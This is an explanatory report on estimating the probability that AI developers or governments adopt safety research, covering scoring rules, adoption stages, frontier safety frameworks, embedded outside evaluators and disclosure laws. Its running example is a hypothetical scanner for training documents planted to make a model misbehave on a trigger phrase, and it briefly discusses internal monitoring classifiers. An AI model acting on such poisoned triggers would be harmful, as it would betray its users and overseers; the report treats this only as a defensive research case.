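# Estimating the probability that AI developers or governments will adopt a research output

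## Why the chance of adoption needs a number

Forecasting the adoption of research means estimating the probability that a particular organisation will use a piece of research by a particular date. This matters in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, because many researchers cannot apply their work themselves. A university group may devise a better test for dangerous behaviour, but only the company that trains a model can run that test before release and act on the result. A think tank can draft a reporting rule but needs a government to make it law.

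Here, a research output is any method, tool, evaluation, dataset, standard or policy proposal that others could use. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. Adoption means that a named developer or government has reached a stated stage of use, from a first trial to routine practice, by a stated date.

Useful research often goes unused. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They add that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. For sexual abuse imagery, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the difficulties are standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users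 can remove too easily. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found a similar gap in the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). None of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they examined included either of two families of defence that are covered by a total of 13 academic papers.

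### Benefit times uptake

If an output does good only when somebody uses it, its expected benefit is a product:

expected benefit = chance of adoption × benefit if adopted

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year on one of two projects. The first is a new training procedure that would prevent 100 serious failures a year at a developer that used it. Adopting it would require the developer to rebuild much of its training system, and the researcher puts the chance of that at 3%. The second is an improvement to a filter that developers already run. It would prevent only 15 failures a year, but its chance of adoption is 40%. The expected benefit is 3 failures prevented a year for the training procedure and 6 for the filter improvement. The training procedure has the higher expected benefit only if its chance of adoption is above 6%, so the researcher needs to know whether the chance is above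 6%, not its precise value.

The best measurements of this effect come from American city governments. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which city departments had tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages to residents. The cities went on to use 27% of the tested changes. They adopted changes with a clearly positive effect only slightly more often than those without one (30% against 25%, a difference that chance could explain). Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent the message, with rates of 67% for changes to existing messages and 12% for new ones. As a result, the adopted changes delivered on average a third of the improvement that the cities would have got by adopting every effective one.

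Those percentages should not be applied to AI developers. The cities had already shown some interest by helping to run the trials, whereas an outside research team usually starts without such a partner. A new letter also costs much less than a new step in training a model. The arithmetic still applies, as does the warning against treating the strength of a result as a measure of the chance that anyone will use it.

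The second term of the product is the average benefit in cases where adoption happens, which may differ from the benefit the researcher has in mind. If the most likely adopter is a small developer with few users, or one that would apply the method to a single minor model, the figure to enter is the benefit from that developer's use. The product also counts gains the adopter would have made anyway by having the same idea independently, and it leaves out some benefits, such as a failed method teaching other researchers what to avoid. For work whose whole purpose is use by a developer or a government, the product is still worth using, with corrections for these problems.

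### Who needs the figure

Researchers need a numerical estimate of the chance of adoption when they choose projects, ideally before they have spent a year on one. Funders need it to compare proposals that have little else in common, such as one for a new evaluation and one for a new law. Standards bodies need it because drafting a standard takes years of committee work. If a requirement depends on a technique that no developer will run, that work is wasted or, worse, companies comply only on paper.

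Instead, these people usually get a sentence such as "labs will probably be interested". One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. "Interested" could mean anything from a polite email to permanent use in the training process, and without a date the claim can never turn out wrong. Two proposals that both include the sentence look equally promising, even if the applicants privately expect very different chances of adoption. A funder also couldn't learn whose judgement to trust from ten years of such sentences.

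Formal priority-setting exercises can also leave out the chance of adoption. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability, then ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. Importance meant how strongly the specialists agreed that solving an area's core problems and "implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant how much progress $10 million could buy over two years. The importance rating assumes implementation and the tractability rating covers only research progress, so neither measures how likely implementation is. An area could rank near the top even if every respondent doubted that any company would use the results. The survey is still useful for judging importance and tractability, though most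 areas had only a handful of raters, but a funder who wants to estimate expected benefit must also estimate the probability of adoption.

Researchers can't count on finding out afterwards whether anyone adopted their work, either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They often did not know whether anyone was using their work. One had posted a benchmark on a public repository, presented it at a conference and talked to people there, and still could not tell whether other developers had taken it up. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on internal tests, user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are enough to show that people can publish a benchmark without learning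 whether anyone uses it, but not how common this is.

### A case to work with

This report uses the same invented case to explain every forecasting method, and all the figures in the case are illustrative. Developers train language models on large collections of text, much of it from the open web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. An outside team publishes a method that scans a collection and flags documents that were probably planted. The team has no access to any developer's data and no agreement with any developer. It wants to know whether at least one of three named developers (A, B and C) will use the method on a released model within 24 months of publication.

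In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which lists this field as detecting modified models or poisoned data, specialists gave it an average of 4.00 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. Four people rated it on each. So a few experts think the problem is worth solving but are only moderately optimistic about how much $10 million would achieve. The team learns nothing about A, B or C from those scores.

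The chance that at least one of three developers uses the method depends on how closely their decisions are linked. If each has a 10% chance of using it and they decide independently, the chance that all three decline is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves 27% for at least one adoption. But developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and face similar costs, so whatever puts one off may well put off the others. If all three always decided alike, the chance of at least one adoption would be 10%. The developers partly resemble one another, so the team chooses a figure in between, 20%.

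### Probability, odds and scores

A probability of 20% means that we expect adoption in about one in five similar cases. Odds express the same belief as the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, which here is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Odds make it easy to update an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose an engineer at developer A asks for the team's code, and such requests are twice as likely when adoption follows as when it does not. The odds then double from 0.25 to 0.50, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. The factor of two is called a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if adoption will happen than if it will not.

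No single outcome can show that 20% was the right number. If developer B uses the method, the team may have been too pessimistic, or its estimate may have been right and this was the one case in five. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a funder gives 20% to each of 50 outputs and developers adopt about 10 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the outputs that developers adopt than to the ones they don't adopt. Because the funder gave all 50 outputs the same probability, its forecasts show no discrimination and don't help it choose among them.

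The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The team's 20% would score (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if one of the developers uses the method and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if none does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores on average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A forecast of 10% or 30% worsens the average to 0.17, and a forecast of 60% worsens it to 0.32.

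The city trials show what discrimination is worth. DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict the adoption rates. On average these people expected 41% for changes to existing messages and 30% for new messages, where the real figures were 67% and 12%. They had the direction right and badly underrated the size of the gap. A forecaster who applied their two averages to all 73 trials would have earned a mean Brier score of about 0.18. Giving every trial the overall rate of 27% would have earned 0.20, and knowing the two real rates 0.14. (Nobody had either of those in advance, so they serve only as yardsticks.)

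The two averages together imply an overall adoption rate of about 33%, while the actual rate was 27%. The 2024 brief calls the experts' overall prediction comparable to the result. But the experts expected the evidence to matter far more than it did. They predicted adoption of 11% for changes with a zero or negative effect, 23% for those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 47% for those with a clearly positive effect. The actual rates were 25%, 25% and 30%. In an earlier working paper of the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) wrote that experts and practitioners overestimated how closely adoption follows the evidence.

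### How little direct evidence there is

Almost nothing is known about how well anyone can forecast the uptake of AI safety research. There is no known study from 2025 or 2026 in which people gave probabilities that developers or governments would adopt particular safety outputs and someone later checked those forecasts, though one may exist inside a company or a funder. There is plenty of research on what practitioners do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. A forecaster can learn from such studies why toolkits stall or spread, but nobody seems to have tested whether that knowledge can be turned into a probability, such as 10% or 40%, that a particular developer will adopt a particular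 method.

The closest thing to direct evidence is FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, an exercise from the summer of 2026 that covers 18 AI safety proposals then seeking money. For each proposal, an automated forecaster estimated the probability that, by the end of 2028, named outside actors would take some costly, publicly documented action because of the work. It made these estimates at three levels of funding so that a donor could see what the money might change. With no donation, the probabilities ranged from 7% to 78%.

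Many of those outcomes are signatures from legislators or citations in official documents, which are quite different from a developer using a method. One outcome closer to the invented case involves Transluce, a research group that makes a tool for examining records of AI behaviour. The forecast probability that two leading developers or government safety institutes would document using Transluce's tools in official evaluations was 21% without the donation and 31% with the full $1.96 million. These figures cover only documented use. According to the rationale in FutureSearch's *ai safety grant donor forecasts*, many such organisations already use the tool privately, a claim taken from Transluce's own website.

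The exercise shows that someone can write uptake questions for very different projects and answer them cheaply, since all 54 estimates together cost $57. Nobody can know how accurate the estimates are before the end of 2028. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the post that presented them to donors, is by an employee of FutureSearch, which sells the forecaster. The company itself claims that its system beats other AI agents on thousands of other questions, but that may not hold for questions about uptake.

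Such estimates can also differ between forecasters. When FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a second AI system, the two systems nearly agreed on Transluce (21% and 25%). But they gave 11% and 28% for the chance that any recognised body would take up a policy group's work on verifying how a model was trained. Their Brier scores will be 0.79 and 0.52 if a body does so, and 0.01 and 0.08 if none does. Either result will favour one system, but a single question is not enough to determine which was better calibrated.

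## What counts as adoption

In ordinary speech, "adoption" can mean that an engineer tried a method once or that a company runs it on every model. A single trial may be many times more likely than lasting use, so a probability of adoption means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to.

### Stages for developers and governments

When people say that a developer has adopted something, they usually mean one of six stages. The table applies these stages to developer A and the hypothetical scanner for planted documents. The deadline is 24 months after publication, except in the last row, where it is a year after A first uses the scanner on a released model.

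| Stage | What has to happen | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | Someone on A's data team reads the paper | 80% |
| Interested | The data team asks for the code or a meeting | 60% |
| Publicly pledged | A announces that it will use the scanner | 3% |
| Trialled | A runs the scanner on some of its own data | 20% |
| Used on a released model | A scans a model's training data, deals with the flagged documents and releases the model | 10% |
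| Still used a year later | A does the same for its newest model at that date | 5% |

The probability that A will adopt the scanner is 60% if adoption means asking for the code or a meeting, and 5% if it means using the scanner on a released model for a year. The data team has an 80% chance of reading the paper and, if it does, a 75% chance of asking for the code or a meeting, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. One in three requests leads to a trial, half of all trials lead to use on a released model, and half of those uses last a year, which gives 0.60 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.05. A is less likely to reach the later stages because they require more time and work. A meeting takes an hour, while permanent use slows down data processing and needs an engineer to maintain the code.

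The public pledge is not a factor in the multiplication, because A could use the scanner without announcing it, or announce it and then not use it.

Government adoption has different stages. Officials may cite a proposal in a published document, consult the public on it, or include it in non-binding guidance. A legislature may write it into binding law, and an authority may then enforce that law through investigations, orders or fines. Governments can skip stages, for example by passing a law without earlier consultation or guidance. They are also slow. If a law would take effect only in three years, it has no chance of being enforced within two.

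### Citation, influence and symbolic use

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, by the sociologist Carol Weiss (1979), describes seven ways officials can be said to use research. Two come close to adoption as defined here. In one, a discovery passes through applied research into a product. In the other, an official with a decision to make finds a study and acts on it. In a third, which Weiss calls the interactive model, officials draw on many sources at once, and nobody can isolate what one study contributed.

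Other uses of research don't change the decision. Officials use research politically when they cite it for a position they already hold. They use it tactically when the mere existence of a study helps them, for example by giving them a reason to delay. Both are often called symbolic use. Weiss calls it "enlightenment" when ideas from research gradually change how officials see a problem. Her last meaning treats research as part of a society's intellectual life, subject to the same fashions as policy.

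Developer A could respond to the paper in several ways without using the scanner on a released model. It might cite the paper in a technical report, which would show only that one of the report's authors knew of it. It might quote the paper's lowest estimate of the danger to defend a decision not to check its data. After an incident, it might commission its own study and mention that study to journalists. Or its engineers might start to worry about planted documents and take text from fewer websites, which might prevent more attacks than the scanner would.

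A forecaster can avoid counting symbolic use as adoption by tying each stage to an action that requires the adopter to give something up. Scanning a training collection takes computing time and staff, and delaying a release costs revenue. Adding a sentence to a report takes almost no effort, so it's weak evidence that anything else has changed.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. These frameworks are the best-documented case of developers adopting a safety proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed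 to publish such documents, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. If all twelve were among the twenty that had agreed to, 60% of those twenty had kept their commitment.

That 60% is the share of companies that published a policy, and the policies vary a good deal. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. By METR's count, nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven say the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing for danger. A forecaster who defined adoption as publishing a policy with conditions for halting development would have counted eight companies out of twenty, or 40%.

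The commitments are also weak by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and seven companies got zero for the role of internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores cover only what companies have written down. A company may do more or less than its document requires, and phrases such as "may consider" often leave the choice to the company.

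There is less evidence about whether developers follow the frameworks in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the frameworks as measures that developers "intend to implement". They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks are meant to produce this behaviour, but the evidence for it comes from the companies' own accounts. These are three of the twenty companies, or 15%, but the other seventeen haven't necessarily failed to follow their frameworks, as some may never have trained a model capable enough to need such safeguards.

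Conditions for halting development are even harder to assess, because they apply only when a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Until that happens, nobody can observe whether a company would stop. A question about whether a company will honour such a condition therefore needs "not tested" as a possible answer, as well as yes and no.

In December 2025 METR still listed Anthropic among the eight, but a rewritten version of the company's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company still has a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a forecast that it would keep a published framework would count as correct, while a forecast that an unconditional pause pledge would still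 be in force at the end of 2026 would not. A forecast of "a policy that contains some condition for pausing" could be disputed, because a company that won't pause when it has no lead might still pause when it has one.

Governments have taken up the idea too. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The proposal is therefore binding law in California, but enforcement is a separate question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November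 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Whether the suit counts as enforcement of the framework rule depends on which laws the state relies on.

A Californian developer that publishes a framework today may only be obeying the law, so a forecaster can't treat the framework as a voluntary adoption like those of 2023. A company may also promise less if it can be fined for breaking its own framework.

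### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two developers made a pledge that outsiders could check against practice within three months. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately (quoted in full in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month executives of six companies signed a White House accord with weaker wording, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*), which a short review with little access might satisfy.

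Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove certain kinds of confidential information. No other evaluator has this level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access and reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

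Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic, because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. In Weiss's terms, this is a charge of tactical use. METR's later reports are mixed evidence for the charge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. An evaluator kept only for appearances would have had little reason to publish that. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

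OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots, which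 OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that they satisfy the White House accord.

Suppose a forecaster in September had given an 80% chance that OpenAI would "adopt embedded evaluators" by the end of the year. If adoption means that outside evaluators start work inside the company under a signed agreement, it happened, and the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04. If adoption means employee-like access, and the judge agrees with the critics that OpenAI didn't grant it, the same forecast gets 0.64. Nobody can yet judge the last stage, ongoing access, for either company. METR's access at Anthropic can't have lasted a year before October 2027, and OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are not "ongoing" unless it renews them.

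### Hard cases

Even with a well-chosen stage, reasonable people would judge some cases differently, most commonly cases of partial use. Developer A might scan its English web text and skip everything else. The team could require that A scan at least half of the web text used to train the model. Half is arbitrary, but setting the threshold in advance prevents the team from moving it later to suit the result. DellaVigna and colleagues also needed a rule for partial adoption in their city trials.

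Developers also rarely copy an outside method exactly. B might read the paper and write its own scanner, with a different statistical test. The team should list the method's essential steps beforehand and count any tool that carries them out. One such step might be searching the whole collection for groups of documents that link an unusual phrase to unusual behaviour. The choice of essential features can change the count considerably. METR's count of companies that have adopted frontier safety frameworks falls from twelve to nine if a framework must include capability thresholds. Cohere is one of the three that drop out, as its framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

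If only one team at C uses the scanner, whether that counts as adoption depends on whether C releases the model. If researchers try the scanner on a small model that C never releases, that is a trial. If a product team uses it on a minor model that C then releases, that counts as adoption under the event "used on a released model", but with a correspondingly small benefit. OpenAI's agreement with METR also involves partial use, since Mowshowitz reports that the first alignment assessment covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards).

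Finally, a developer can use a method and then drop it. If A scans the data for one model and abandons the scanner before the next, the scanner still counts as "used on a released model", but not as "still used a year later". A question about lasting use therefore needs a fixed date to check, unlike "Will A keep using it?"

### Fix the stage before asking for a number

Suppose a funder asks three people for the chance that A will adopt the scanner. An engineer thinks of a request for the code and says 60%. A manager thinks of use on a released model and says 10%. A colleague who has seen many internal tools abandoned thinks of lasting use and says 5%. All three may agree with every row of the table, but they are estimating the chances of different events. Their average, 25%, doesn't estimate any of these events, and further discussion won't bring their answers closer. If the scanner would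 prevent 100 failures a year when used on a released model, the funder will now expect it to prevent 25. Had the funder asked about use on a released model, all three would have said 10%, which implies 10 prevented failures.

The right stage to count as adoption is usually the one at which the benefit begins. For the scanner, this is use on a released model, since a trial on old data protects nobody. For a reporting law, it may be the date on which the law binds companies, if most of them comply without waiting for a fine. It is often useful to ask about one earlier stage too. By asking about trials within 12 months, the team can get an answer while it can still change its plans, and can see whether a low forecast comes from doubts about interest or about what follows a trial.

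A forecaster who counts only strict stages of adoption may miss the most common uses of research. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of picturing a single decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for evidence and applies it. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, draws on a 1977 article by Weiss to argue that officials use research more to understand problems than to find solutions. She thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than direct application. METR's idea for frontier frameworks, for example, spread to twelve companies, a European code and a Californian law, but each company wrote its own version. Someone who had asked in 2023 whether developers would adopt a METR document word for word would have missed nearly all of this influence.

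The remedy is to ask about a wider event but keep the required stage of adoption strict. In 2023, a forecaster could have asked whether at least five developers would publish policies tying stated levels of capability to stated safeguards by the end of 2025. For the scanner, the wider event might be that A, B or C publishes a description of any check for planted documents that it has run on a released model's training data. The team might give this a 30% probability, compared with 20% for use of its own method, because the wider event includes tools built on other principles but excludes those that developers keep secret. A yes would be weaker evidence of the team's own contribution, because the developers might have added such a check anyway.

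Some influence is too diffuse to count as adoption. The team can guess its value and list that guess separately in the estimate of benefit, so that a funder can see it and discount it. For an essay meant to change how engineers think about a danger, that guess may make up most of the estimate, and the probability that a named developer adopts anything will matter much less.

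## Writing a question about a private decision that can be settled

Once a forecaster has chosen the stage that counts as adoption, somebody has to settle the question, which means deciding after the deadline, by rules written beforehand, whether the forecast event happened. This may take a few minutes of reading for a new law, but it may be impossible for a training method, because most of what a developer does to its data and models is hidden from outsiders. If developer A never mentions the scanner for planted documents, it may have ignored the scanner or may be using it without saying so.

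### What secrecy does to a forecast

The disclosure rate is the chance that an adoption becomes publicly known, given that it happened. There is also a smaller chance that a question settles as yes although nobody adopted anything, perhaps because a journalist mistook a trial for routine use. This is the false-positive rate. A question can settle as yes in either way, so the two chances add up:

P(settles yes) = P(adopted) × disclosure rate + P(not adopted) × false-positive rate

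Suppose a forecaster thinks adoption has a 40% chance, the disclosure rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 2%. The chance of a yes is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.212, or about 21%. Someone who sees only the 21% may conclude that developers have little interest in the method, even though the forecaster gives adoption a 40% chance.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of adoption:

P(adopted) = (P(settles yes) − false-positive rate) / (disclosure rate − false-positive rate)

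Here the chance of adoption is (0.212 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.40. The answer depends heavily on the disclosure rate. If developers disclose 90% of adoptions, the same 21% implies a 22% chance of adoption, and if they disclose 25%, it implies 83%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on 21% but disagree widely about the chance of adoption, so a funder learns more by asking each of them for the chance of adoption and the disclosure rate separately. The separate estimates also help a team decide what to do. If its forecast is low because of secrecy, it can try to arrange a confidential answer from the developer, but if nobody wants its method, it should change the method.

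The same correction applies to a batch of settled questions. If 8 out of 50 similar questions settle as yes (16%), the estimated adoption rate is (0.16 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 29%. Two more yes results would raise it to 38%. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any sampling error, so a small batch gives a very uncertain estimate.

Secrecy also limits what anyone learns from the result. In the example, 79% of questions would settle as no, but adoption would have secretly happened in about a quarter of those cases (0.20 / 0.788). Yes results are much more reliable, with 94% of them genuine. But this is true only when adoption is fairly likely. If the chance of adoption were 2%, genuine yes results would occur 1% of the time and false ones almost 2%, so about two in three yes results would be wrong. Questions about unlikely adoptions therefore need stricter rules of evidence.

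No one is known to have measured how often AI developers disclose the safety methods they use, so a forecaster has to guess. The rate probably varies by method. A company has a reason to publicise a safeguard that reassures customers, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about the scanner, because an attacker who knows how it works can plant documents that it will miss. Secrecy may be one reason FutureSearch forecast only a 21% chance of documented use of Transluce's tools.

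### Wording

When a question is loosely worded, an estimate can depend more on how the forecaster reads it than on the evidence. One contestant in a forecasting competition put the chance that an AI-created song would reach the top 20 at anywhere from about 5% to 80%, depending on what the judges would count as AI-created.

One forecaster wanted to ask whether AI developers would break the promises in their frontier safety frameworks, but found many of the promises too vague to use. Google DeepMind's framework described protections that "may" be applied. OpenAI said that if a model reached the highest level of risk, the company would "focus our efforts" on solving the problem, a promise that almost any activity could satisfy. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for attackers without state backing to steal a model, but did not specify a probability or who would judge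 it.

The forecaster's solution was to count an action as a commitment only if the company introduced it with a word such as "will" or "shall" and required it before continuing to develop or release a model. A company would break a commitment by formally weakening it or by failing to carry it out, and the judge would read doubtful cases in the company's favour. These rules make the question much clearer, but the two kinds of breach come to light at very different rates. Anybody can compare two versions of a public document, so Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) could report as fact that Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause training. But to show that Anthropic had broken its promise about theft, the judge would need credible reports that its leaders privately thought theft was "not unlikely" and had then made no attempt to improve security.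 A breach could easily happen without such reports, so a forecast of 5% might come from a forecaster who trusts the company or from one who expects no leaks.

The question also applied only if a developer had built a model that would reach a stated level of danger "if tested". Unless someone runs the test, nobody can tell whether the question applies, so a question's condition needs to be written as carefully as its main event.

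A good question names the adopters and lists which subsidiaries, successors and contractors count. It specifies the stage of adoption and which essential steps another tool must include to count as the same method. Whether the developer got the idea from the research needs a separate question. The question should set two deadlines, one for the adoption and a later one for the evidence, because a developer may publish its account of a model months after releasing it. It should also specify what evidence counts and who will judge it.

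Finally, the question needs a rule for how it settles if nobody finds out whether the output was used. Most questions on public platforms settle as no unless someone shows that the event happened. That rule is simple, but it makes the question about disclosed use rather than use. The writer should state this so that forecasters can allow for it and all estimate the same thing.

### What developers publish

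The first place to look is usually the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. It covers a particular released model, which is the right stage for many questions, but it may not name any methods. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it improved the model's alignment at several stages, from the mix of data in early training to the way it graded results in reinforcement learning. A judge could not use that statement to settle whether OpenAI had scanned its data for planted documents, because it would also be true if the company had only removed some low-quality websites.

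Companies are sometimes more specific. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. It also says that OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a stated capability use tools. This would settle whether OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring, but not whether it uses the classifier from a particular academic paper, which is often what the researchers who developed it want to know.

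A company's published framework describes what it intends to do, so it can settle whether the company pledged to use a method but not whether it uses it. Staff statements can be more informative, because an engineer at a conference may name the exact method. But the engineer may know only one team's practice, and "we use it" could describe a single experiment. A judge should accept such a statement only if it identifies the stage and comes from a named person with direct knowledge of the work.

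Audits give outsiders access to evidence that companies withhold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A developer that gives an assessor private information can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible. The first is the best of current practice, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An audit can therefore raise the disclosure rate considerably if someone asks the auditor to look for the method and the company lets the auditor disclose the answer.

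### What the law makes public

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish safety information. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework, which it can do in a system card. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal.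 A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch". The law does not require a company to name the methods it uses to clean its training data, so developer A could comply fully without disclosing that it uses the scanner.

California's law helps more when a company does make a claim. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If A's framework includes scanning for planted documents, and A reports that it scanned a model's data, a judge has more reason to believe the report than before 2026. In the formula, the law probably lowers the false-positive rate more than it raises the disclosure rate.

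New York will add similar public frameworks and reports. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California already collects such summaries and exempts them from its public records law. Those summaries may answer a question about A's practice, but an outside judge can't see them. New York's new AI office will publish an annual report of its observations about the safety of these models, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The report need not identify each company's methods.

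Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, which begin on 1 January 2028 for companies that already qualify (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or materially departed from them. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), with discretion over what to remove to protect its trade secrets and security (DLA Piper, 2026). These audits could settle a question about the scanner if A has included scanning in its framework, but otherwise the auditor has no reason to check for it.

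The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but their risk disclosures go mainly to regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California's law. The Act is therefore less useful to a judge outside government. A European official might know whether A uses the scanner long before anyone else could settle the question.

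American law could also change before a long-running question closes. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws, but a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. A question that relies on the Illinois audits should specify what evidence the judge will use if those audits never take place.

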